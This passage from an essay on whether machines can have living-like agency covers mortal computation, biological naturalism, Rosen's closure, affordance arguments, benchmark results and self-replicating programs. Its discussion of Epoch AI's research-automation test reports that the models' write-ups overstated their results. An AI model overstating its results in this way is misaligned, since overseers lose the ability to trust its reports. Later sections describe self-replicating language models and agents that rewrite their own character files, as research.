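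Kleiner argues from this that consciousness, if it is a computation, must be a mortal one. Any system that performs an immortal computation must be able to perform the reference operations, and some conscious animals presumably cannot. But a circuit that can only add gives the same sums as an addition program, even though it cannot run programs. Kleiner's proof therefore works only if the circuit and the program count as performing different computations.

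Ororbia and Friston take mortal computation much further than Hinton's engineering proposal. They connect it with existentialist writing on how death shapes life, and with the enactivist idea that a living system produces and maintains its own boundary. In their view, intelligent behaviour is closely tied to surviving in an environment that could destroy the system. "Mortal" here means both depending on one piece of hardware and having to maintain oneself, but a machine can depend on its hardware without having to maintain itself.

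Hinton's kind of mortality makes a system hard to replace, but it does not make the system work to stay in existence. For example, nobody could copy a trained memristor crossbar exactly, but it keeps its weights without power, so anybody could pause it. After a year in a drawer, it would carry on much as before. Like a violin with a unique sound, it would be lost in a fire and does nothing to prevent that.

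### Seth's biological naturalism

The need to keep going is central to Seth's theory of consciousness. Biological naturalism, as Seth defines it, holds that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Seth's argument starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Some predictions are about the outside world, while others are about the body's condition and help control it, for instance by keeping blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth connects these predictions about the body with emotions and moods, in which things feel as if they are going well or badly.

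According to Seth, this regulation continues down to single cells, since every neuron has to maintain itself. He cites work by the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful by-products of metabolism. When such a neuron fires, it is both signalling and maintaining itself, so a silicon replacement that copied only the signals would leave out the self-maintenance.

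*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that a conscious machine would have to be "in some relevant sense alive", but it does not require life to be based on carbon or conclude that artificial consciousness is impossible. Seth admits he has no conclusive argument that life is necessary. If he is right, the barrier is architectural, because it applies to today's computers but does not rule out living machines.

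In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses belong only to living things so far. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI and build robots with bodies, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind. Self-maintenance might be useful in machines too. Kleiner thinks biological naturalists therefore face a dilemma. If they name a definite property, near-future machines may have it and would then count as alive. If they keep switching to whatever property machines still lack, their position only tracks the current gaps between machines and living things.

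Kleiner avoids the problem by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single formal description fits everything that can feel pain. This definition would exclude machines more firmly, since engineers need a formal description to build from. But it drops the link with metabolism that made Seth's position informative, and it is hard to see what observation could confirm it.

*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical review, reports a similar objection from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably are already. His claim about robots is plausible, but his claim about desktops is not, because they make none of their own parts. The review also quotes the philosopher Matthias Michel's complaint that sponges and yeast regulate themselves too, so self-regulation cannot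 explain what separates conscious from unconscious processes.

Michel's complaint does not affect the biological account of agency, which is meant to include yeast. Kleiner's dilemma is also much less troubling for that account, because someone who thinks agency requires self-maintenance can name that property and accept that a machine with it would be an agent.

### Organisms that stop

Some organisms can be paused. A tardigrade, an animal usually less than a millimetre long, curls up and loses almost all its water when its surroundings dry out. Its metabolism falls too low to measure, and it can revive years later when water returns. Some bacteria form spores that last even longer. British scientists released anthrax spores on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and 1943, and some were still viable about 40 years later. Fertility clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196°C.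 In 2025 a woman in Ohio gave birth to a boy from an embryo frozen in 1994.

These cases refute the popular claim, made in Freethink's *Why death matters*, that the ribosomes driving life's machinery "must never halt". Ribosomes in a dry tardigrade or a dormant spore have halted or nearly halted. The cases also count against the link premise, because if the ability to stop and restart without loss meant that nothing could matter to a system, nothing could matter to a tardigrade.

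One reply is that the suspension is never perfect. The DNA of a dried tardigrade slowly breaks up, and the longer the animal stays dry, the less likely it is to revive. But disks and memory chips lose data over time too, so this is a difference of degree.

Defenders can also say that a dried tardigrade is not acting, and that its needs return when it is rehydrated. That is reasonable, since the biological conditions for agency apply to what a system is doing at the time. But by the same standard, we should judge a program by what happens while it runs, so it doesn't matter that someone could pause it.

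A better reply is that organisms cannot stop at just any moment. A tardigrade has to dry slowly enough to make protective molecules, and usually dies if it dries too fast. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* takes several hours to build a spore. For these organisms, shutting down is a way of maintaining themselves. An operator, however, can halt a program between any two instructions without the program having to run anything first.

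Frozen embryos weaken this reply, because technicians prepare them for freezing. The technicians replace much of the water in the embryos' cells with protective chemicals and cool the embryos quickly so that ice does not form. Suppose technicians could freeze an adult instantly, at any moment, without harm. Food and injury would still matter to that person before the freezing and after the thaw. So an organism can be pausable at any time and still have something at stake.

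The argument supports only a narrower contrast. An active bacterium in its normal surroundings falls apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself, while a running language model stays intact when it stops producing text. This difference is real, but it is another example of the machine's lack of self-maintenance, and the possibility of pausing the machine adds nothing to that point.

### A robot that has to find its own power

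In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots in Bristol that returned to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. They switched between exploring and recharging depending on their own condition, much as Bickhard's bacterium switches between swimming and tumbling. But if one ran out of power on the carpet, it stopped but stayed intact, and it could run again once someone charged it.

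On Mars, running out of power can destroy a rover. NASA's Spirit, which landed in 2004, needed solar power for the heaters that protected its electronics from the cold, so its drivers on Earth parked it on slopes facing the winter sun. In 2009 it got stuck in soft soil and could not tilt towards the sun for the next winter. It sent its last message in March 2010. A rover that found sunlit slopes without human drivers would have to keep acting to avoid destruction.

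Such a rover is mortal, so the mortality premise does not rule it out. Engineers could load its program into a twin but could not restore the frozen body, so the storage premise holds only for the software. The argument from pausing and copying therefore does not apply to robots unless a robot is just its program.

*From Maps to Metabolism* repeats an objection made by some critics of AI that a robot's sensors only deliver numbers to its controller, so adding a body leaves the program as cut off from the world as before. On this view, the battery level is just another number. But a bacterium's receptors also turn sugar into an internal signal, so the bacterium differs from the robot in what it does with the sugar afterwards.

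Di Paolo reports Jonas's stronger objection, that a goal-seeking machine's purposes "do not feed back into its constitution". The self-driving rover is a partial exception, because reaching the slope determines whether its electronics survive. Yet sunlight only protects the rover's existing parts, whereas sugar becomes part of the bacterium. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* makes the same distinction, accepting that robots could have real homeostasis (keeping their internal conditions stable) but not autopoiesis. Anyone who uses Bickhard's switching as the test of agency must either count the rover as an agent or also require closure of constraints. Di Paolo leaves open whether an artificial system would have to metabolise to have purposes of its own.

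### A program tied to one failing device

A program running on an almost ordinary computer could also lose the protection that storage provides. Some chips already use tiny random differences between their transistors to produce an encryption key that exists nowhere else. If only one such key could unlock a program's data, a copy would be useless on any other machine. The data could also be kept in memory that loses its contents within seconds unless the program itself rewrites them. If the memory cells also failed one by one, the program would have to keep moving its data to working ones.

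Nobody could pause this program for long or run it elsewhere, so the storage premise is false for it. It would still fetch instructions and data from a shared memory, like any other program. Conventional computers make lossless storage easy, and users want it, but the architecture does not require every program to be storable without loss.

A defender might answer, with Liu, that the designers imposed this risk and could have kept a spare copy. But once they have discarded every means of rescue, nobody can exempt the program from its fate, and it passes Liu's test. Excluding it because people set it up would face the objection from origins again. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) raises the same question by proposing to build death into learning agents so that their own condition matters to them, as does *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), which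 proposes exposing language agents to cumulative damage.

A better reply for defenders is that the mortality premise states only a necessary condition. A sandcastle can cease to exist, yet nothing matters to it. Unlike a sandcastle, the imagined program is precarious, because it disappears unless it acts. But it does not make the memory cells or circuits it runs on, and when the last working memory cells fail, it cannot build more. A defender can therefore grant that the program is precarious and still deny that it maintains itself as a living cell does.

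## Limits claimed for every algorithm

A machine that built its own chips, or used none, could escape most of the objections discussed so far, but two arguments would still apply if it worked only by running algorithms. Robert Rosen argued that no algorithm can fully model a system that builds all the machinery it uses to build itself. Other scientists argue that organisms keep putting things to uses that nobody could have listed beforehand, and that algorithms cannot do this. If either argument is right, the barrier is one of principle, and new hardware could overcome it only by doing something other than computing.

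### Rosen's metabolism-repair system

Rosen began working on the problem in the 1950s and gave his best-known account in *Life Itself* (1991). He took from Aristotle the idea that a "why" question can have several kinds of answer. If b = f(a), we can explain b by pointing to a, the material that went in, or to f, which turned the material into b. Rosen called a the material cause and f the efficient cause. When lactase splits milk sugar, the sugar is the material cause of the products and lactase is the efficient cause.

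In physics, f is usually a law of nature, which physics does not explain further. In an organism, f is something like a set of enzymes, which the organism itself made. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) sets out Rosen's system in three steps.

1. Metabolism, f, turns nutrients A into products B, so B = f(A).
2. Enzymes wear out, so the organism needs a process that makes new ones from its products. Rosen called this repair, Φ (phi), and wrote f = Φ(B).
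3. Whatever does the repairing wears out too, so something has to make it. Rosen called this replication, β (beta), and wrote Φ = β(f).

Something must then make β, and so on without end. Rosen stopped the regress by replacing β with B, which the organism already makes, so that Φ = B(f). Metabolism then produces B, B produces the repair process, and the repair process produces metabolism. The organism still takes in food and energy from outside, but it produces everything that does the making. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation and considered it the defining property of life. The idea of closure of constraints developed partly from it.

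Mathematically, the system is a chain of maps:

f: A → B

Φ: B → H(A, B)

β: H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B))

Here A is the set of possible nutrients, B is the set of possible products, and H(A, B) is a set of maps from A to B, each representing a possible metabolism. Repair takes a product and gives a metabolism. Replication takes a metabolism and gives a repair map.

A toy example with positive numbers shows how a product can act as a map. Suppose that every metabolism multiplies its nutrient by some number n, and that each repair map has its own fixed number m and turns a product b into the metabolism "multiply by m × b". If the nutrient is 2 and the metabolism is "multiply by 3", the product is 6. The repair map has to turn 6 back into "multiply by 3", so m × 6 = 3 and m is ½. Only one repair map fits, so the product and the metabolism together determine it, which closes the loop.

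The loop would not close if we also allowed a repair map that gives "multiply by 3" for every input. Two repair maps would then fit, and the product could not determine which one to rebuild. Rosen's construction therefore requires that different repair maps always give different metabolisms, a condition that López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, call stringent. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) adds that, contrary to Rosen's suggestion, the replication map does not follow from the rest of the system, and proposes treating it as a postulate about living things.

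Rosen's three maps are also hard to find in a real cell. *A biochemically-realisable relational model of the self-manufacturing cell* (Hofmeyr, 2021) replaces them with the enzymes, the internal milieu and the membrane transporters, which produce one another. The model also includes formal causes, which determine what a process makes. For example, a gene's sequence determines which protein a ribosome assembles. This version has a clear biochemical meaning and is still closed to efficient causation.

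### Why Rosen thought no program could capture it

Rosen called a function simulable if a Turing machine, given any valid input, stops with the right answer. He called a system a mechanism if all its models are simulable. He argued that every mechanism has a largest model, which contains all the others and divides into separate parts with separate jobs.

In such a system, an enzyme counts as one item when it makes something and as a different item when it is made. Each maker therefore needs another maker, and the loop becomes an endless chain. But a mechanism has only finitely many parts, so Rosen concluded that a system closed to efficient causation is not a mechanism and must have at least one model that no Turing machine can run.

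This does not rule out artificial life. The mathematical biologist Aloisius Louie, who defends and extends Rosen's work, points out that Rosen called life non-computable but did not say it was impossible to build.

In *A Category Theoretical Argument* (2006), the computer scientists Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded that Rosen's proof is wrong and that some of its central notions are ill defined. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), they pointed out that the proof depends on assuming that, for a mechanism, deriving a model by analysing the whole is the exact reverse of building one up from parts. If this fails for some machines, the proof does not cover them.

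### A program that writes the program that writes it

Mossio, Longo and Stewart wrote a program with the closure that Rosen thought no program could have. They used the lambda calculus, a notation that the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s. In this notation, the function that squares its input is λx.x², for example. A function can take any function as its input, including itself, and the calculus can compute exactly what Turing machines can.

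In this notation, fA means "f applied to A", and Rosen's equations become

fA = B

ΦB = f

Bf = Φ

The first equation lets us replace B with fA everywhere, and the third then lets us replace Φ with (fA)f. The second equation becomes

((fA)f)(fA) = f

So f has to be something that stays the same when a certain operation acts on it. Call the operation G:

G = λx.((xA)x)(xA)

We need an f for which Gf = f, which mathematicians call a fixed point of G. The lambda calculus has a standard way to find one. Let W be the function λx.G(xx), which applies its input to itself and then applies G. If we feed W to itself, the rule for W gives

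WW = G(WW)

WW is therefore a fixed point of G, and f = WW solves the equation. The other two programs follow from f, since B = fA and Φ = Bf. So f outputs B, which outputs Φ, which outputs f. Mossio and colleagues call this "a quite ordinary circularity in functional programming". The formula is short and finite, but the regress that Rosen found remains, because a computer could keep expanding the formula forever. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) also accepts that the lambda calculus solves Rosen's equations.

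Mossio and colleagues call their solution an existence proof and say it need not resemble any real metabolism. They propose that programmers look for more lifelike solutions, and relax Rosen's equations to make this easier. Replication, for instance, should not have to use enzymes as its raw material, since cells do not make nucleic acids out of proteins.

A defender of Rosen could object that his definition of a simulable function requires halting, and the loop never halts. Mossio and colleagues accept that his proof might be formally correct if "computable" covers only functions that always halt. But that restriction would exclude much of ordinary computing, including the universal Turing machine, which runs forever on some inputs. Like a bacterium, an operating system also has no final answer to produce.

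Other researchers have built closed systems that run. Keo, in *A Categorical Sketch for Viability*, gives a Rosen-type model with only 16 states and lists what happens in each. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) describes a simple metabolism-repair system run on a computer. In 1994, Walter Fontana and Leo Buss used the lambda calculus as an artificial chemistry. Their simulation repeatedly picked two functions at random, applied one to the other, and added the result to the population. When Fontana and Buss excluded functions that copied themselves, groups formed in which the functions kept producing one another.

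### What Rosen's defenders reply

Louie and others argue that these programs do not address the real difficulty, which is that the efficient causes in an organism are impredicative. A definition is impredicative if it refers to a collection that includes the thing being defined. Rosen wrote in his last work that no algorithm can build anything impredicative.

"The tallest person in the room" is impredicative because it refers to a group that includes the tallest person, yet a program could find that person from a list of heights. Mossio and colleagues give a more technical example, System F, an impredicative formal language that has served as a basis for practical programming languages. They also deny that Rosen's equations are impredicative. The equations define three things in terms of one another, which is circular but does not refer to any collection. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey,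 who had themselves argued from impredicativity, later accepted that it has no necessary connection with what Turing machines can compute.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) uses Hofmeyr's "starting problem" to distinguish a cell from a program that merely feeds its results back into itself. In Hofmeyr's model, none of the three kinds of maker can start working until all three are present. But no living bacterium has to solve this problem, because it inherits a working set from its parent cell. A programmer can also avoid it by loading all the parts of a simulation at once.

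Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats organisms as if time and material made no difference, and that it fails once time is included. A cell's current enzymes make the machinery that will make its later enzymes, so the circular dependence becomes a sequence that a computer can work through.

López-Díaz and colleagues try to accommodate both sides of the dispute. They represent an extended version of Hofmeyr's system as a group of communicating automata, following an earlier suggestion that several automata might do what one could not. They still conclude that life is "hypercomputational", meaning beyond what Turing machines can do. But the automaton they specify does little more than count how often each catalyst has worked and retire it after a fixed number of uses, which any computer can do. One ordinary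 computer can also simulate a finite group of such automata by running one step of each in turn.

Rosen's defenders have a better reply, based on his distinction between a simulation and a model. He required a true model to have efficient causes arranged like those of the organism. In a Turing machine, the only efficient cause is the reading head, and the symbols that stand for enzymes are material it acts on. Mossio and colleagues accept this, and agree that no existing program produces its own reading head and that life is not computable in this sense.

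The two sides therefore agree that functions in a program can produce one another and that the hardware stays outside the loop. They disagree about whether such a loop counts as closed, which depends on the difference between simulating a process and carrying it out. Whichever side is right, the point about the reading head does not apply to every algorithm, because a program that ran its own chip factory would produce its own reading head.

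Some defenders instead read Rosen as making a claim about incompleteness. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) say that algorithms may be able to reproduce most of what an organism does, and that Mossio and colleagues' program does not refute Rosen. On their reading, Rosen claims that every formal model leaves out some behaviour, and that a model extended to include it will leave out something else. They compare this to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that an algorithm can list, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

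Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that a given consistent formal system of arithmetic cannot prove, but nobody has identified anything a bacterium does that no program could reproduce. Such a behaviour would matter for agency only if an agent needed it, and simple models already reproduce how bacteria swim towards sugar. Mossio and colleagues suspect that a complete model of life may be non-computable because of turbulence and other unstable dynamics inside cells, but they say that this has no full formal argument and that closure would not be the reason. Rosen's work therefore gives no good reason, so far, to believe that living-like agency in machines is impossible in principle.

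### Engine blocks and coconuts

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman have a separate argument, based on affordances, that does not need Rosen's mathematics. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A step offers a way up and a locked door prevents entry, but only for a creature that might want to climb or enter.

Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. It belongs in a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, or a rack for wine bottles, which fit in the cylinders. Its corners can crack coconuts. They claim that nobody can list all the uses in advance, though they do not claim that the number is infinite. They also argue that nobody can deduce one use from another, because a paperweight needs only to be heavy, while cracking coconuts requires hard corners.

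An algorithm, they argue, works by deduction within an ontology, which is the stock of objects, properties and rules that its designers or its training gave it. A planning program could work out that an engine block opens coconuts if it already had three pieces of information:

- The block has rigid, sharp corners.
- Hitting a breakable thing against a rigid, sharp corner breaks it.
- Coconuts are breakable.

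If a program can work out a use for an object, that use was already implicit in the information the program had. Roli and colleagues compare the program's world to a box of Lego bricks, which can be combined in a huge number of ways, but only in ways the bricks permit. People can also cut up the bricks and tape them together. Because nobody can list all the possibilities after that, Roli and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can deal with them, and that organisms are not Turing machines.

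Roli and colleagues do not think a body would help. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, and that it moves left when pushed. The robot cannot tell which discovery is useful until the coconut opens, and if the task takes several unrelated steps, it cannot tell whether it is getting closer. They say it could succeed only by blind luck.

### From "cannot be listed" to "cannot be learned"

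Children learn to understand new English sentences, even though nobody can list all the sentences of English. A learner needs a way to respond to new cases and some feedback about whether the response worked, but it does not need a list of everything it may meet.

Roli and colleagues would say that new sentences are only new combinations of known words, but much novelty in living things also comes from combining existing elements. Nearly all proteins consist of the same 20 amino acids, and a new protein is a new sequence of them. A person who cracks a coconut on an engine block for the first time uses muscles they already had. If new combinations of old elements count as real novelty in organisms, they should count in machines too.

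An ontology can also be closed at one level and open at another. A robot's camera may deliver a million numbers between 0 and 255, and its arm may have seven motors. In principle, one could list every possible image and every sequence of motor commands in advance. Neither list would include the category "nutcracker", but the robot can acquire something like it by finding that certain movements, with objects that look a certain way, open coconuts. Roli and colleagues describe a mathematical puzzle whose solution is to stop treating numerals as quantities and count the closed loops in their shapes, so that 8096 gives five. A program would be stuck if it received only the quantity 8096, but a picture of the digits would give it the loops to count.

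Thompson's evolved circuit is a more direct counterexample. The search program did not represent the electrical effects that the circuit came to use, but it found the circuit anyway because it tested each candidate on a real chip. The chip's physics provided possibilities that neither Thompson nor the program had listed.

This search did depend partly on luck, and Roli and colleagues are right that it can take very long when several steps must all work before there is any reward. Organisms face the same problem of time, since they often found new abilities through random mutation and selection over many generations. Learning programs now shorten the search by using what they have learned elsewhere. For example, a language model asked for odd uses of an engine block was trained on text about hardness, weight and coconuts, though that text may also have included this example.

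Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that neural networks can discover categories for themselves. They answer that designers still choose the data and the measure of success, and that a learner with no bias would have nothing to guide its search. But every learner needs bias, including a newborn animal, which inherits its biases from ancestors that survived. If the real problem is that designers choose the goal, the argument is no longer about what algorithms can discover.

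### Judging what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues extend the argument about using objects to noticing what matters. They use the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small worlds, in which every problem is well defined, and large worlds, in which most are not. A chess program operates in a small world, but a foraging animal lives in a large one, where it has to decide which of many sights and smells deserve attention before it can begin to solve any problem.

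Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can identify what is relevant in general. Relevant things, they say, have no property in common. A shadow, for example, may matter in one situation and not in the next. If a program searches for the relevant features, it first has to decide where to search, which is another problem of relevance that needs its own search, and so on. They say rules of thumb do not help either, because a system must recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose the right rule.

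The same regress would paralyse an animal that had to make each of these decisions before the next. Animals avoid it because some of their responses require no decision. Jaeger and colleagues explain that bacteria came to distinguish good from bad chemicals "purely based on endless runs of trial-and-error in countless generations of ancestors". A bacterium's receptors respond only to certain molecules, so it never has to decide whether to attend to the others.

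Training can stop the regress in a machine in the same way. A language model does not have to search for a rule about which words in a passage matter, because training has already set the numbers in its attention mechanism that determine how much weight each word gets. The model may well give weight to the wrong things in an unfamiliar situation, but so do animals, such as moths that circle a lamp.

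Jaeger and colleagues can still say that nothing is relevant to the model itself, because it has no goals of its own. This repeats the argument from self-production, which may be correct but does not establish a separate limit on what algorithms can work out.

### ARC-AGI-3 and an attempt to automate research

Roli and colleagues also predict that algorithms will fail at tasks that require improvising, shifting perspective or dealing with ill-defined situations. Jaeger wrote in 2023 that there had been very little progress on such abilities in 70 years, and he saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon.

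The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a reasonable test of part of this. It is a set of small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%, which at the time seemed to support Jaeger's view.

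By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A limit on all algorithms would still have applied in November, so the low scores in March must have had some other cause, such as how developers had trained the models or connected them to the environments.

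People wrote each environment's rules and decided what counts as winning, so a defender can reply that each is a small world. But Jaeger describes a small world as one in which "nothing ever remains obscure or hidden" from the algorithm, and these environments hide their rules from the player. The gap between Astra's two scores may be better evidence for the defender. If the people who adapted the setup helped the model concentrate on the right things, they partly judged relevance for it. But that help cannot explain the 70.3% on the standard setup.

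Research is closer to a large world, because the researcher has to decide which ideas are worth trying. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

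This fits the prediction of Roli and colleagues better, since the models could not simply recombine a known solution. But Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew about the human method, and they did better but still did not fully solve the task. Something other than the lack of a new idea must have held those two back. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% is also weak evidence of impossibility, because a low score could reflect either a permanent limit or a skill that is still developing. The ARC-AGI-3 scores from March are a reason not to assume that the limit is permanent.

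Roli and colleagues also give mathematical discovery as an example of insight that no algorithm can have. They cite Andrew Wiles, who described his work on Fermat's last theorem as stumbling through a series of dark rooms. AI systems have since solved well-known open problems in mathematics. One can still deny that these systems had insights as Wiles did, but not on the grounds that they can't solve such problems.

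### Why task scores do not settle agency

A bacterium would still be considered an agent even though it would score zero on ARC-AGI-3. A high score also doesn't make a model an agent in the strict sense, because the model would have remained intact even if it had lost every game.

Jaeger accepts that algorithms can outperform people at many tasks but calls what they do mimicry. Roli and colleagues admit that observers may be unable to tell whether a system is an organism-like agent or an algorithm that imitates one. They answer that their account of agency explains more because it also covers how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a good reason to study self-maintenance in organisms, but not to expect algorithms to fail at any particular task.

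According to Roli and colleagues, algorithms cannot find new affordances, ultimately because they cannot want anything. If an algorithm does find new ways to reach a goal, then either it has wants or finding them does not require wanting anything. Task scores cannot show which explanation is right, but the second is simpler for a system that does not maintain itself. For example, Thompson's search program found new uses for a chip, and few people would say that it wanted to.

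## Self-reproducing and self-maintaining programs on ordinary computers

While Rosen's defenders and critics argued about what algorithms can do in principle, other researchers wrote programs that reproduce or sustain themselves on ordinary hardware. Their results show how much of a cell's organisation is possible without changing the hardware. Von Neumann produced the first design a few years after his plan for the stored-program computer.

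### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. His answer has four parts:

- a constructor, A, which reads a coded description and builds whatever it describes
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, C, which starts the constructor, then the copier, and gives the new description to the new machine
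- a description of A, B and C

Each machine X has a description, d(X). Given d(X), the constructor builds X and the copier makes another copy of d(X). If X is A + B + C, the result is a second complete machine with its own description, and it can reproduce in the same way.

In von Neumann's design, which he worked out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, the machine uses its description in two ways, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. Without the copier, the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. The design also allows evolution. Suppose the description covers an extra device, D, that plays no part in reproduction. An error in copying the description of D gives the offspring a different D, and the offspring pass the change on. An error in copying the description of the constructor usually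 leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

He then designed a detailed version as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life, but with 29 possible states per cell instead of two. Nobody ran such a machine until 1994, when a computer emulated it. According to Agüera y Arcas, the machine had 6,329 cells plus a tape of 145,315 more, and took 63 billion steps to reproduce once. It read the tape and used an extending "writing arm" to print a working copy of itself.

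Agüera y Arcas matches the parts of von Neumann's design to parts of a cell in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* The ribosome is the constructor, DNA is the tape, and DNA polymerase, the enzyme that duplicates DNA, is the copier. Because von Neumann's constructor is also a universal computer, Agüera y Arcas regards the design as essentially a proof that "in order to replicate, you need to be a computer". He thinks that life appears wherever things evolve to replicate and compute, which would make the chemistry of life on Earth incidental.

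The design shows that a universal computer can reproduce, but not that everything that reproduces is a universal computer. In 1984 Christopher Langton designed a loop of 86 cells that reproduces by reading and copying its own description but cannot do general computation. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that universal computation does not guarantee reproduction either. They constructed a grid that can run any Turing machine but allows only trivial reproduction. Moving heads read and write the cells, as in a Turing machine, and each head marks the cells it has visited. A head halts when it enters cells marked by another head, so heads cannot exchange information or make new heads. A program in this grid can print its own description, but nothing can turn that description into a second working machine.

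A weaker claim survives, which is that cells follow coded instructions. Few people dispute that.

Living-like agency depends on self-maintenance, which is also different from reproduction. Nothing wears out in von Neumann's grid, and his self-reproducing machine cannot repair itself if somebody changes one of its cells. A mule normally cannot breed, but it rebuilds its body every day.

### Programs that copy themselves

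Von Neumann designed his machine in detail. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked whether self-copying programs could appear without a designer. They filled a "soup" with 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. The programming language has only ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and form loops. Most bytes do nothing. Each round has three steps:

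1. The system pairs programs at random and joins each pair into a string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string for a limited time. Instructions and data share the string, as they share the memory of a stored-program computer, so the programs can overwrite themselves and each other.
3. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, even though the system does not score or reward programs. Luck in the initial bytes does not explain this, because a takeover happened within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 22% of runs in which the experimenters planted a handwritten replicator. Random mutation was not necessary, since about half the runs without it still produced a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote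 themselves and one another.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Google, has weakened that conclusion. It used a direct test that could detect replicators without waiting for a takeover. In a similar soup, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million when drawing completely random strings. But drawing random strings in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000, and one small adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, although they cannot spread through the soup without it.

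The choice of language also matters, because a language can be capable of general computation without reliably producing replicators. SUBLEQ has a single instruction but can compute anything that other languages can. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write in it is 60 bytes long, and no replicator arose by itself in billions of executions.

A successful replicator keeps its pattern common by copying itself over other programs faster than they or mutations destroy it. Replicators also emerged, typically within about a minute, in a version with all the code on one undivided tape of 65,536 bytes. This weakens the objection that the experimenters decided what counts as an individual when they cut the code into 64-byte strings. Cotler and colleagues make the more serious objection that the interpreter does nearly all the constructing. A program in the soup copies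 its description, but the system that will run the copy already exists. Von Neumann's automaton also builds a new constructor, although the rule governing its grid is given.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether a language model could reproduce with inherited variation. Perfect copies of a model's weights would be easy to make, but they would have no variation for natural selection to act on. Hintze instead gave each model a "genome", a short program that the system uses twice, as in von Neumann's scheme. Software called the box carries out each generation.

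1. The box runs the genome, which builds a small language model and trains it to recite the genome.
2. The box prompts the trained model with the phrase "Let there be life!", and the model writes out the genome from memory, byte by byte.
3. The box runs the new genome. Any mistakes in the recitation are mutations.

The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long and trained networks with about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring genomes were exact copies. Every copying error was fatal, because almost any change to the code stopped it from working. Hintze therefore wrote a version with 48 extra lines that set properties such as the network's size and how fast it learned, so that an error in those lines would usually alter the model without breaking it.

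A population of 100 such models began with a version that copied itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. Each model received 40 trillion arithmetic operations and could use whatever remained after training to produce offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies, mainly because one mutation widened the network and another raised its learning rate. In an earlier run that selected only for speed, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places as a parent. Its offspring were sterile, so the population died out one generation later.

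Hintze concludes that these models are alive under a Darwinian definition, in the way that viruses are, with the box acting as the host cell. This is a reasonable reading of the definition, but only the genome lasts, and it is a text. Each trained model outputs the genome and does nothing to prolong its own existence. The lineages can also stop evolving. In a further experiment, the weights served as the genome, and the program they produced copied and mutated them. In twelve populations, the mutation instruction became a comment, which computers ignore, and the programs made perfect copies from then on.

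Larger models are much harder to reproduce by training. Hintze trained a newly initialised model on text generated by a pretrained model with 600 million parameters. After 2 billion tokens, the new model scored about a third as far above chance as the pretrained one on standard tests. Generating the text and training on it would take about two days on a rented data-centre processor. This difficulty is an engineering obstacle, because cheaper hardware or better training methods could reduce the cost.

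### Programs that can run out

Two other studies from 2026 concern individuals instead of lineages. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks without assigning them tasks. Each agent had a lasting memory and a few text files describing its character and how it should act. The software loaded these files whenever the agent woke, and the agent could rewrite them. Every call to the underlying model drew on a budget, and running out counted as death.

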